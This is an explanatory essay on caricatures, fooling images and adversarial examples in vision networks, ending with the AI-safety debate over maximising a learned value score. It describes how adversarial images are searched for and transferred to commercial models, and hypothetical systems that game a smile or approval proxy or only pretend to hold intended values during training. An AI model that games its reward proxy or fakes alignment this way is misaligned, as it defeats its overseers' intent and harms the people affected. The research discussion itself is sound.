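A simple classifier shows where the preference comes from. Suppose that two equally common classes differ in one measurement $x$. In class A it follows a bell curve centred on +1, and in class B one centred on −1, both with a variance of 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of A are

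$$\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+1)^2/2}}=e^{2x},$$

so the probability of A is

$$P(A\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}.$$

This probability is 0.88 at $x=1$, the most common value in class A, and 0.998 at $x=3$. Examples at 3 are rarer within class A than examples at 1, because A's bell curve is lower there by a factor of $e^{2}\approx 7.4$. Confidence still rises because B's curve falls by a much larger factor between the two points. In the caricature formula, the point at 3 is a caricature of the typical A with $k=3$, measured from the midpoint between the classes.

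Being typical of A is therefore different from being clearly A rather than B. The most typical value is 1, but confidence keeps rising as $x$ increases, so no value is most clearly A. The second explanation of the caricature advantage could work the same way. If A and B are people an observer remembers accurately, exaggerating A's face makes it less like A but even less like B.

Animals' responses do have a peak, which this classifier's confidence does not. The traditional account, which goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Spence, adds one. Reward creates a tendency to respond that fades with distance from the rewarded stimulus, and lack of reward creates a tendency to hold back that fades in the same way. If both follow the bell curves above and have equal strength, the response is

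$$r(x)=e^{-(x-1)^2/2}-e^{-(x+1)^2/2}.$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $x-1=(x+1)e^{-2x}$, which puts the peak at about 1.2 instead of 1. Moving the unrewarded stimulus from −1 to 0 moves the peak further, to about 1.54. Birds trained to tell two colours apart show the same pattern, with a larger shift when the colours are closer together.

The direction of the shift depends on the alternatives as well as the rewarded stimulus. When there are unrewarded stimuli at equal distances on both sides, the two tendencies to hold back cancel out and the peak stays at 1. *When time matters* used this design and reports no peak shift. For a network, the alternatives are the other training categories, so a network trained to tell faces from cars may respond most strongly to a different exaggeration than one trained to tell faces from animals, even if both learned from the same faces.

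People can also respond more strongly the more extreme a stimulus becomes, like the classifier whose confidence never peaks. For example, someone who works out the rule "the greener one wins" should always choose the greener colour. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* notes that peak shift emerges when something makes such rules harder for people to use.

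### Caricatures in face-recognition networks

Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, applied the caricature formula to three-dimensional scans of 140 heads. They changed the shape and surface colouring, with $k$ from 0.25 to 1.25, and pictured each version from five angles under two kinds of lighting, which gave 7,000 images. They tested two networks trained to identify people in ordinary photographs. Each network turns an image into a list of numbers, and two images count as the same person if their lists are similar enough.

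The table shows the probability that the network gives a higher similarity score to two images of the same person than to two images of different people of the same sex. Guessing would give 0.5.

| $k$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101-layer network | 0.735 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Smaller network | 0.673 | 0.911 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

Hill and colleagues conclude that caricaturing improves identification, but nearly all of the improvement in these figures is between the anticaricatures, which are closer to the average face, and the original faces. Caricaturing the original faces raised the smaller network's score by only 0.002 and made no visible difference for the larger network, which was already almost perfect. A harder test, with blurred images or many more people, would leave room for caricatures to show an advantage.

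The similarity scores are more informative. As $k$ rose, images of different people became less similar to each other, while the average similarity between images of the same person hardly changed. The larger network also treated a caricature as almost equivalent to the undistorted face. This fits the second explanation of the human advantage, that fewer other faces closely resemble a caricature. The networks responded this way after learning from ordinary photographs, without exaggerated examples. An advantage for exaggerated faces is therefore poor evidence that people's memories are exaggerated, although the result doesn't show that those memories are accurate.

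Caricatures of one person were also slightly more similar to each other, across angles and lighting, than undistorted images were. In a two-dimensional map of the larger network's responses, the caricatures lay near the centre of that person's cluster. So an image can be central in a network's representation of a person without being typical of how the person looks.

Cartoon faces differ more from photographs than caricatures do, in ways the caricature formula doesn't control. *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films* (2026) compared how well models recognised characters from 100 films. DINOv2, which doesn't specialise in faces, did far better than a network designed to recognise human faces. Specialising may have made the face network's features too narrow for cartoons, although the two models also differ in architecture and training images. Including a wider margin around each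 face generally helped a lot, so recognition may depend partly on hair or clothing.

Some recent work on generating caricatures assumes that networks can already evaluate them. *CaricHarmony* (2026) uses a face-identity network to keep a person recognisable in a highly exaggerated drawing, and *CaricatureGS* (2026) scores its three-dimensional caricatures by similarities computed with CLIP and DINO. A high score shows that the image suits the scoring network, but finding out whether people would recognise the person requires human observers.

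### Checking whether people and networks exaggerate the same things

Even if people and a network both do better with caricatures, they may be using different features, because the caricature formula exaggerates every difference at once. In the invented face above, people might benefit from the longer nose and a network from the closer eyes. Hill and colleagues' scans record shape and colouring separately, so a researcher could exaggerate only one of them, or one measurement at a time, and record how much each change helps people and the network. If the same changes helped both across many faces, that would be good evidence that they use the same features.

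The test also needs control images, such as an anticaricature and a lateral distortion, that differ from the original by the same amount as the caricature. If a network identifies all three equally well, it only tolerates distortion. Better performance on the caricature than on the controls would show that the direction of the change matters.

Testing a wide range of $k$ would also help, because people's responses don't keep growing indefinitely as faces are exaggerated. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* reports that extreme caricatures activate parts of the human brain that respond selectively to objects. A network that agrees with people about mild caricatures may still differ from them on extreme ones if its "face" score keeps rising after people have stopped seeing a face.

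A vision-language model may have memorized well-known caricatures of celebrities, just as it may have memorized well-known illusory faces. To avoid this, a researcher could show the model photographs of several unknown people, followed by a caricature of one of them.

Researchers can also search directly for the image that draws a network's strongest response, a method called activation maximisation. An odd-looking result does not necessarily mean that the network has learned the wrong concept. The two-class classifier above uses the exact bell curve for each class, and no other rule would make fewer errors, yet its confidence is higher for a rare example at 3 than for a typical one at 1. Similarly, gull chicks respond most strongly to a striped rod, but they still get fed by their parents.

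An odd image is more informative when we can tell what it exaggerates. If a face has enormous eyes and hardly any nose, the network may be relying on the same features as people but exaggerating them. A "horse" image that consists mostly of a photographer's source tag would be evidence of a shortcut, because adding more of the tag does not make an image look more like a horse to people. The interpretation also depends on what the researcher asked for. A classifier's score usually measures how clearly an image belongs to one category rather than the others, so the image that maximizes it is not the network's representation of a typical face.

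## Fooling images

A *fooling image* is one that a network labels with high confidence but that people do not recognise as anything relevant. Searching for the image that draws a network's strongest response often produces a picture that means nothing to people. In one well-known case, a network labelled a pattern of red lines on a white background as a baseball with over 99% confidence.

A fooling image contains no object that people can recognise, whereas an adversarial example is an altered photograph in which people still recognise the original object. The scattered pixels that are enough for a network to classify a photograph also look meaningless, but they come from a real picture, and the network usually labels them correctly. Sockets that look like faces differ from fooling images because people see the face too.

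### Searching for a strong response

Activation maximisation can target any output or internal unit of a network. With an image classifier, it works like this:

1. Choose a response $s$, such as the softmax confidence for "baseball".
2. Start from a flat grey picture or faint noise.
3. Calculate the gradient of $s$. For every pixel, this gives the rate at which the response would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
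4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the response.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the response is high enough or stops rising.

If $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps and $\eta$ is a small step size, each step is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x s(x_t).$$

Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the network's weights instead of the picture. If a researcher starts from a photograph and limits how much each pixel can change, the same steps can produce an adversarial example.

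The resulting image depends on which network response the search maximizes. To raise the "baseball" logit, a search has to add features that the network uses as evidence for a baseball, but a search for high softmax confidence can also succeed by lowering the logits of the other classes.

### Evolved pictures

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for such images using AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, and LeNet, which misread fewer than 1% of handwritten digits. Instead of gradients, they mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's outputs. Their program kept the highest-scoring image so far for each category. It repeatedly picked one of these at random, altered a copy, and let the copy replace the best image in any category where it scored higher.

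Nguyen and colleagues represented the pictures in two ways. In the direct version, each pixel mutated separately, so the pictures looked like television static. In the indirect version, a small network drew the whole picture, as with Kumar and colleagues' skulls, and the pictures tended to have symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website had already bred recognisable pictures this way by choosing the ones they liked, and Nguyen's team hoped that its own would be recognisable too.

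On LeNet, evolved pictures of static and evolved patterns both reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, though they looked nothing like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations the median was only 21.6%, although 45 of the 1,000 categories had a picture that scored at least 99%. The patterned pictures reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) gives AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs as 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. Gradient ascent produced a third kind of fooling image, also with 99.99% confidence.

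Many of the patterned pictures contained features of the category. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from such pictures and found that confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been raising it. They conclude that the networks tend to learn parts and textures rather than the overall structure of an object. The result at least shows that these networks did not strongly penalize repetition that real objects rarely have.

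Some of the images also fooled other networks. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64% of the patterned pictures evolved for one of them, but both were at least 99% confident for only 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, agreed on the label for 17% to 21%. These rates of agreement are far above chance for 1,000 categories, so the pictures contained some features that both networks responded to and others that only one did.

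### Retraining and what has changed

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by putting the fooling images in a new category, retraining the network, and evolving new images against it. This failed with LeNet. The median confidence varied from round to round, but was still 99.15% for the last of the 15 networks in the series. With AlexNet, one round of retraining cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%.

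However, when Nguyen and colleagues showed the retrained AlexNet 70 of the recognisable pictures from the website, it put 45 of them in the new category. That category was meant for images that people cannot recognise, but the network had partly learned to detect the drawing style.

Both networks are now old, and their confidence figures are weak evidence about current models, but the weakness lasted much longer. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) still got noise-like patterns when they optimised pixels directly for CLIP. They also cite adversarial images from 2024 that transferred to the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models of the time, and write that no solution has emerged at scale.

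Nguyen and colleagues suggested that generative models might be harder to fool than classifiers. A classifier estimates only the probability of a label given an image, so it can assign a huge region of possible images to "baseball" although photographs of baseballs occupy a tiny part of it. A generative model also estimates how likely the image itself is, so it could lower its confidence in a label when the image is improbable. The researchers could not test this because the generative models of the time did not work well on large photographs. Later studies cast doubt on the idea by finding that generative models can assign high probability to images unlike those they were trained on.

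### Why confidence grows far from the data

Softmax has to divide all of the probability among the known categories, and only the gaps between their logits matter. Suppose there are two categories and one logit is higher by 0.5. That category gets

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5}}\approx 62\%.$$

If the gap is twenty times larger, the result is $1/(1+e^{-10})$, which is over 99.99%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the gap nearly always grows without limit in a large class of networks. A *ReLU* is a unit that outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and similar steps is *piecewise linear*, meaning that it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a fixed weighted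 sum of the pixels plus a constant.

Take any input $x$ and multiply all of its values by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it along a straight ray. The regions have no dents, so a straight line can't leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that last region, the gap between the two logits is

$$f_1(\alpha x)-f_2(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_1-v_2)\cdot x+(a_1-a_2),$$

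where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the weights for the two categories and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the constants. The second part stays the same while the first grows in proportion to $\alpha$. If the constants are equal, the ray is already in its last region and the gap is 0.5 at $\alpha=1$, then the gap is 10 at $\alpha=20$, and confidence has gone from 62% to over 99.99%. With more categories, the one whose logit rises fastest wins. The exceptions are inputs for which two categories tie exactly and networks that give two categories identical weights in some region, which Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely after normal training.

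Pixel values have a maximum, so a real image can't be scaled up indefinitely, and the theorem does not directly cover images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested images by scaling up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then cutting the values back to the permitted range. Networks trained in the ordinary way on four datasets still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images.

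Some classifiers avoid high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also prove that a network whose units respond only near stored training examples spreads its probability almost evenly across the categories for inputs far from all of those examples. For ordinary networks, they tried two changes to training. The first added noise images and trained the network to give every category equal probability on them. The second searched near each noise image for the version that the network classified with the highest confidence, and trained on that version instead. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, so the lowest possible value is 0.10.

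| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise images | With optimised noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise optimised for high confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Training on plain noise stopped the network from being overconfident on plain noise, but a search could still find fooling images close by. Retraining LeNet on fooling images had failed in a similar way, because each new search found images that fooled the retrained network. Including the search in the training worked much better for fooling images near noise. It did not change the network's confidence on the related photographs, and the network could still reach 99.9% confidence on noise if Hein and colleagues scaled the values up far enough.

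These causes explain how confidence can be high without any resemblance to the training pictures, but not why the "baseball" had red stitching. To produce the stitching, the search must have found features that the network had learned from real baseballs, and people may be able to see some of them.

### Whether people can read fooling images

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the patterned pictures and asked them to guess the network's label. In the first experiment, 200 people chose between the network's label and a label taken at random from the other pictures. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

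A round golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, so colour alone could produce this result. Zhou and Firestone therefore offered the network's second choice as the alternative, which for the bagel was "pretzel". Most people still chose the network's first choice more than half the time. In later experiments, people chose from all 48 labels at once, and about 90% of them agreed with the network at above-chance rates. This was also true when they were asked only "What is this?", with no mention of a machine. In the published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone infer at least some meaningful similarity between the features that people and machines prioritise.

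Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and objected to their measure of agreement. It counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person guessing at random will match the network once on average, so about 45% of people who guessed would count as agreeing with it. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half of the pictures. Average agreement is a better measure of how well people could interpret the images.

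| Task | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Network's label out of 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| "What is this?", 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight static pictures | 29.0% | 12.5% |

All of these figures are above chance, but a few pictures, including one that looks like a chain-link fence, account for much of the agreement. On 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance.

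Dujmović and colleagues then changed the labels people could choose from. For a picture of a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled a volcano, they offered "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have a similar glowing shape. Across ten pictures, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were similarly plausible and 49.8% of the time when they were random. Guessing would give 25%. People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out labels that did not fit, then guessed among the rest.

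Agreement in this comparison is low partly by design, because the researchers chose competing labels that they thought fitted the picture. But the network also had those labels among its 1,000 options and still gave its own answer over 99% confidence. It based that answer on something in the picture other than the visible features that narrowed the options for people.

Their test with new pictures resembling television static does not depend on competing labels. They made images that AlexNet or another network, ResNet-18, labelled confidently, and asked people which of three best matched a category. Agreement with the network was at chance overall, and was not significantly better for any single picture. People might fail on static because they cannot see the exact pixel values that a network receives, as Zhou and Firestone suggested. This explains failures on the patterned pictures less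 well, since the same algorithm made some that people could recognise and others for the same category that they could not.

Later evidence on whether people are sensitive to such patterns at all comes from adversarial examples. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph that contained neither a cat nor a truck. They had used networks to guide the changes, so that one version was slightly more cat-like to the networks and the other slightly more truck-like. People could look for as long as they liked. They tended to choose the cat version when asked which was more like a cat, and the truck version when asked which was more like a truck. Their choice changed with the question, so they were not just picking the clearer or more distorted picture.

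The effect was reliable even when no colour value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, but it was tiny. At that size, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. Inattentive answers would pull the human figure towards 50%, though Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor. People and networks therefore share some sensitivity to these patterns, but the patterns affect networks' choices much more.

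### Predictive features that people ignore

A pattern that people ignore may still be good evidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an image into a number. With two categories labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]>0.$$

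It is *robustly useful* if this remains true after an opponent has made the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\big]>0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is a *non-robust feature*.

For example, suppose images have 10,000 pixels whose brightness values vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The mean value is 0.02 in one category and −0.02 in the other. A single pixel is weak evidence of the category, but the average over all the pixels has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. The two categories therefore lie two standard deviations on either side of zero, and the sign of the average gives the right label 97.7% of the time. Shifting every pixel by 0.04 toward the other category cuts this to 2.3%. The shift is 4% of a pixel's normal variation, so a person would hardly notice it.

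Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use such features. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, chose a new label at random, such as "cat", and changed the photograph very slightly so that a standard network classified it as a cat. They then stored it with the label "cat". They did this to a whole training set, so nearly every picture looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on these pictures still classified unaltered photographs with good accuracy.

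The second network learned something about real cats, so the small changes were not meaningless quirks of the first network. The test photographs were unaltered, so the way they were made could not reveal the label, as it could with the pixels that Carter and colleagues selected. The patterns that the second network learned must therefore also occur in real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable because they use predictive features that people do not use. Networks trained on similar data learn similar features of this kind, which helps explain why images that fool one network often fool another.

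Other researchers dispute how general or how strange these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people use to recognize objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) judges non-robust features by a stricter standard, whether a network can learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights without using predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues also mention such cases. A fooling image could therefore contain real but unfamiliar evidence, a quirk of one network, or both. One way to tell is to test whether it transfers to independently trained networks.

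Which predictive features should count is also a philosophical question. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use non-robust features in their own categories if they could see them. A network that uses these features has learned the concept of a cat well if the intended concept is whatever best predicts the label, but its concept includes something extra if the intended one is the category as people recognise it.

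### Making optimised images recognisable

Training can make a network less dependent on non-robust features. In *adversarially robust training*, a program first searches for the small change to each training picture that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network gets the changed picture right. With weights $\theta$, error $L$ and a maximum change of size $\varepsilon$, the aim is

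$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on this research, describes an attack by Madry and colleagues on a digit classifier trained in this way. The attack now made changes that people could understand, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7. The essay also describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo altered photographs to change the answers of robust networks. The alterations changed people's answers too, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The alterations measured up to 30 on a scale where two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart.

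Fort and Whitaker left the network alone and changed the search. They used CLIP and looked for an image whose representation was close to that of a text, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". Instead of adjusting the pixels directly, they built the image from components $P_r$ of many sizes, from a single colour (1 by 1) to full resolution (224 by 224):

$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

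The tanh function keeps every pixel in the valid range. At each step, the program enlarged the components to full size and added them up. It then made 32 copies of the result, each with a random shift and some noise, and adjusted all the components together to raise the average score from three CLIP models.

This parametrisation favours broad shapes. Suppose that enlarging a coarse component copies each of its values to a block of $n$ pixels. The gradient for that value is then the sum of the $n$ pixel gradients. If these are equal, the sum is $n$ times as large as each one and the whole block changes quickly, but if they alternate between brighter and darker, they cancel. The search therefore tends to find large shapes first, although it can still produce fine noise because the full-resolution component can represent any image.

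Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the search. Optimising pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Adding the shifts, noise and several models gave some structure but no coherent picture. The complete method gave recognisable volcanoes and street scenes, though none of the models had been trained to generate images.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the inside of Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google. They took the model's internal representation of a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer and subtracted the average representation of 100 other words to isolate what was specific to that word. They then searched for an image whose representation at the same layer pointed in the same direction. Finally, they showed the image to GPT-5, which had played no part in the search, and asked what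 it depicted.

Wybitul and colleagues tested over 100 concepts at seven layers. Even at the first layer, GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations. These figures come from questions that named the type of thing, such as "What animal is in the image?" A random guess at the season would be right a quarter of the time, so the 70% is less impressive than it looks. Without the hint, only animals were reliably recognisable. Wybitul and colleagues point out that a failure proves little, because the search may have missed a suitable image.

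If a second model also recognises an image, the image does not depend only on quirks of the first model, but people may still not recognise it. Dujmović and colleagues also tested 20 fooling images that ten different networks labelled confidently and with high agreement. When people had to choose between the networks' label and competing ones, they chose the networks' label slightly less often than expected by chance. Wybitul and colleagues therefore treat recognition by people as a stricter requirement, which their method does not yet reliably meet.

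### Whose concept the picture shows

A recognisable volcano might reveal CLIP's concept of a volcano, or the constraints on the search might have supplied a human concept of it. A preference for broad shapes that survive small shifts makes an image look more natural, but it contains nothing about lava or smoke, so those details had to come from CLIP and the text. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models produced much worse pictures than others under the same method, which would be surprising if the constraints alone made the pictures recognisable.

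Other constraints contain far more information. In *MIMIC*, Jain and Stergiou (2025) searched for images that would make vision-language models answer with a chosen word. They measured quality by a distance between the statistics of the resulting images and those of real images, with lower values being better. For a model based on LLaMA3-8B, optimising the answer alone gave a distance of 422. Making the model's internal statistics match those it computed from real pictures of the target reduced this to 317, and further rules about smoothness and realism reduced it to 178. A search for "macaw" that uses statistics from photographs of macaws already contains part of the answer. One could check how much this matters by combining macaw statistics with the target "library" and seeing which of the two appears.

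Constraints can also remove part of the learned concept from the image. Fort and Whitaker penalised images that matched the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP otherwise tended to give higher scores to pictures with the content spelled out in letters. The written word "volcano" is apparently strong evidence of a volcano for CLIP, and the penalty hides this feature while improving the picture. Ilyas and colleagues make the same objection to explanations in general, since forcing an explanation to look sensible to people can conceal features that the network uses.

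The noise-like image and the recognisable one can both closely match the same text, so the network accepts both as a volcano. The recognisable image shows that features people use are enough to produce this response. It can't show that those features are necessary, and the noise-like image is evidence that they aren't.

Robust training gives somewhat stronger evidence, because it changes which images the network accepts. In the experiments with robust networks, human-like changes appeared when the search limited little more than the size of the change. But people had already built an assumption into the training, that a small change to the pixels never changes what a picture shows. A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises the worry that such training only makes a network rely less on particular features, without fixing the underlying problem. Testing the network on a kind of attack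 that the training did not include, such as a change of colour or pose, would help to check this.

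## The argument over the most face-like image

Fooling images are part of a long dispute about AI safety. Suppose someone searches for the image that a network scores as most face-like, and the result looks nothing like a face. A system that learned a value such as human happiness from examples, and then pursued whatever scored highest, might end up equally far from what people meant.

### Smiles as a goal

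The dispute began with a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws for robots would always be ambiguous, and that a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes in them. He wanted machines to learn from built-in values, as animals do. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition permanently into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour. He warned against reducing these values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

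Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine. Hibbard (2003) replied by email that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness is associated with family life, food, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that the happy sound of his wife's voice pleased him, but that he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

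By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" that filled the galaxy. Hibbard (2006) answered that a super-intelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, so these pictures would not fool it. Yudkowsky (2006) replied that nobody would have labelled such objects "not a smile" during training, because the system could not yet make them. Once it could make them, the high scores of a vast number of these objects would outweigh people's frowns.

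Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), separates telling two things apart from classifying them as people want. Imagine a training set with three smiles as positive examples, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The system later meets a molecular smiley face. Counting it as a smile is consistent with all the training labels, and so is not counting it. Even for black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images and

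$$2^{\,2^{65{,}536}}$$

ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. A million labels would still leave an astronomical number of these divisions, so the built-in preferences of the learning method have to settle the matter. A superintelligence would easily notice that a molecular smiley differs from a human smile, but noticing the difference doesn't determine which side of the line it falls on.

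Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect recogniser of human smiles would not be enough, because a powerful machine could wire people's faces into a permanent smile. The machine would have learned the intended concept of a smile. The mistake would be using smiles as a stand-in for happiness, and better recognition can't correct that.

In 2004, Hibbard had changed his proposal so that the machine would keep relearning what human happiness looks like, with people's agreement as the reinforcement. He argued that people overwhelmingly agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn this too. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with agreement, because the machine might mass-produce things it classified as programmers saying yes.

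### Faces with noses

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts used faces to argue for the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky had written that human value is fragile, so that if you leave out one component, such as our dislike of boredom, the best possible future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace objected that this only shows what happens when a component is set to zero. A face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face either, but networks trained to generate faces hardly ever omit the nose. She showed eight portraits from This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated faces, and said that she had not picked the best ones, though she had once seen a face there made of neon green goo. People leave things out when they draw a face or list their values from memory, whereas a network trained on many examples makes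 smaller errors of a different kind.

Grace uses $d$ for the distance between human-like values and the values a trained system ends up with. She argues that $d$ doesn't have to be zero, because people's values also differ from one another. She also argues that more data should make $d$ smaller, except when a system only pretends to have the intended values during training, since its actual values could be almost anything.

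Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". That is too short to be a full argument, but it seems to need three premises:

1. A capable optimiser, meaning a system that is good at raising a score, will seek out the options that score highest.
2. The highest-scoring inputs for a learned recogniser of faces are not faces.
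3. A learned score for value would behave in the same way.

If these claims are true, a capable system that pursues a learned value will bring about something that scores extremely well but isn't valuable. The eight portraits are not evidence against this, because nobody found them by searching for the highest score.

### Sampling and maximising

This is also the main objection to the premise about optimisers. The website used a *generative adversarial network*, in which a generator turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator learns to tell these pictures from real photographs. The generator learns to make pictures that are harder for the discriminator to tell apart from photographs. After training, the website only needs to draw random numbers and show the resulting picture. Setting all the random numbers to zero, their most probable value, also gives an ordinary face.

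Diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step, sample too. A user can add guidance from a recogniser, and the strength of the guidance determines how close the process comes to maximising. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the model produces image $x$ without guidance, the idealised result is

$$q_w(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,P(\text{face}\mid x)^{w}.$$

With $w=1$ this is Bayes' rule, which gives the ordinary range of faces. As $w$ grows, the recogniser's score matters more relative to realism.

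Suppose nearly all the images a model produces are ordinary portraits that score 0.99, and one strange pattern scores 0.9999 but has a probability of one in a trillion. A pure maximiser will choose the pattern. A sampler with $w=1$ will almost never produce it, and $w$ has to reach about 2,800 before the pattern is as likely as all the portraits together. The same two networks can therefore produce both typical faces and the most clearly face-like image, which differ much as the typical and most diagnostic members of a class did in the caricature calculation.

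A network can have an excellent model of faces without tending to produce monstrous ones. But sampling is a limitation when the aim is to do better than the examples. Someone who wants an exceptionally good essay won't be satisfied with a typical one, and a system that only samples the plans people would make can't find a plan that nobody would have thought of. Getting better results means giving the score more weight, which moves the system towards maximising it.

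Grace also doubts that capable systems have to be maximisers. A machine could keep a house tidy through very many learned responses, without looking for new and strange ways to make it tidier. If maximising a slightly wrong goal does a lot of damage, customers have a reason to avoid maximisers. She describes this as one incentive among several, and expects the market to favour more goal-directed machines than would be best for society, because some of the damage falls on people other than the customers.

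### Is the highest-scoring image really not a face?

The evidence for the claim is strong for ordinary image classifiers, because evolutionary and gradient searches have both produced meaningless images that classifiers label with more than 99% confidence. The claim is less certain for the kind of network that Grace had in mind. Her critics predicted that the image with the highest score from a face generator's discriminator would be horrifying, but they seem not to have tested this. A discriminator also learns to tell photographs of faces from generated ones, so it should give its highest score to whatever looks most like a photograph, which may not be what looks most like a face.

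The search method also matters. Fort and Whitaker got either recognisable scenes or visual static from CLIP, depending on how they built the image, so a monstrous result is partly due to the search method. Restrictions on the search help only if designers can keep them in place, because a system that optimises only the score will drop any restriction that lowers it.

Another objection is that the recogniser can be retrained. If a search finds a monster, someone can label it "not a face" and add it to the training data. Generative adversarial networks depend on this process, because the discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest pictures. Retraining classifiers on fooling images has had mixed results, and has worked best when training included the search for new failures.

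Retraining works only if someone can recognise the failure and the failure does little harm. Both conditions hold for pictures of faces, since almost anyone can see that green goo is wrong and a bad portrait does no harm, but they may not hold for plans. A plan can look good to its evaluators because its faults are hidden, and after a large enough mistake there may be no opportunity to correct the score. Yudkowsky based his 2006 reply to Hibbard on a similar worry, that the decisive cases arrive too late for anyone to label them.

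Animals, and perhaps people, also respond most strongly to exaggerated versions of things, so a monstrous image doesn't prove that a network lacks the concept. But maximising a response can still be harmful, since a gull chick that spent its life pecking at the striped rod instead of its parent's bill would starve.

### Knowing what a face is and having a score that is safe to maximise

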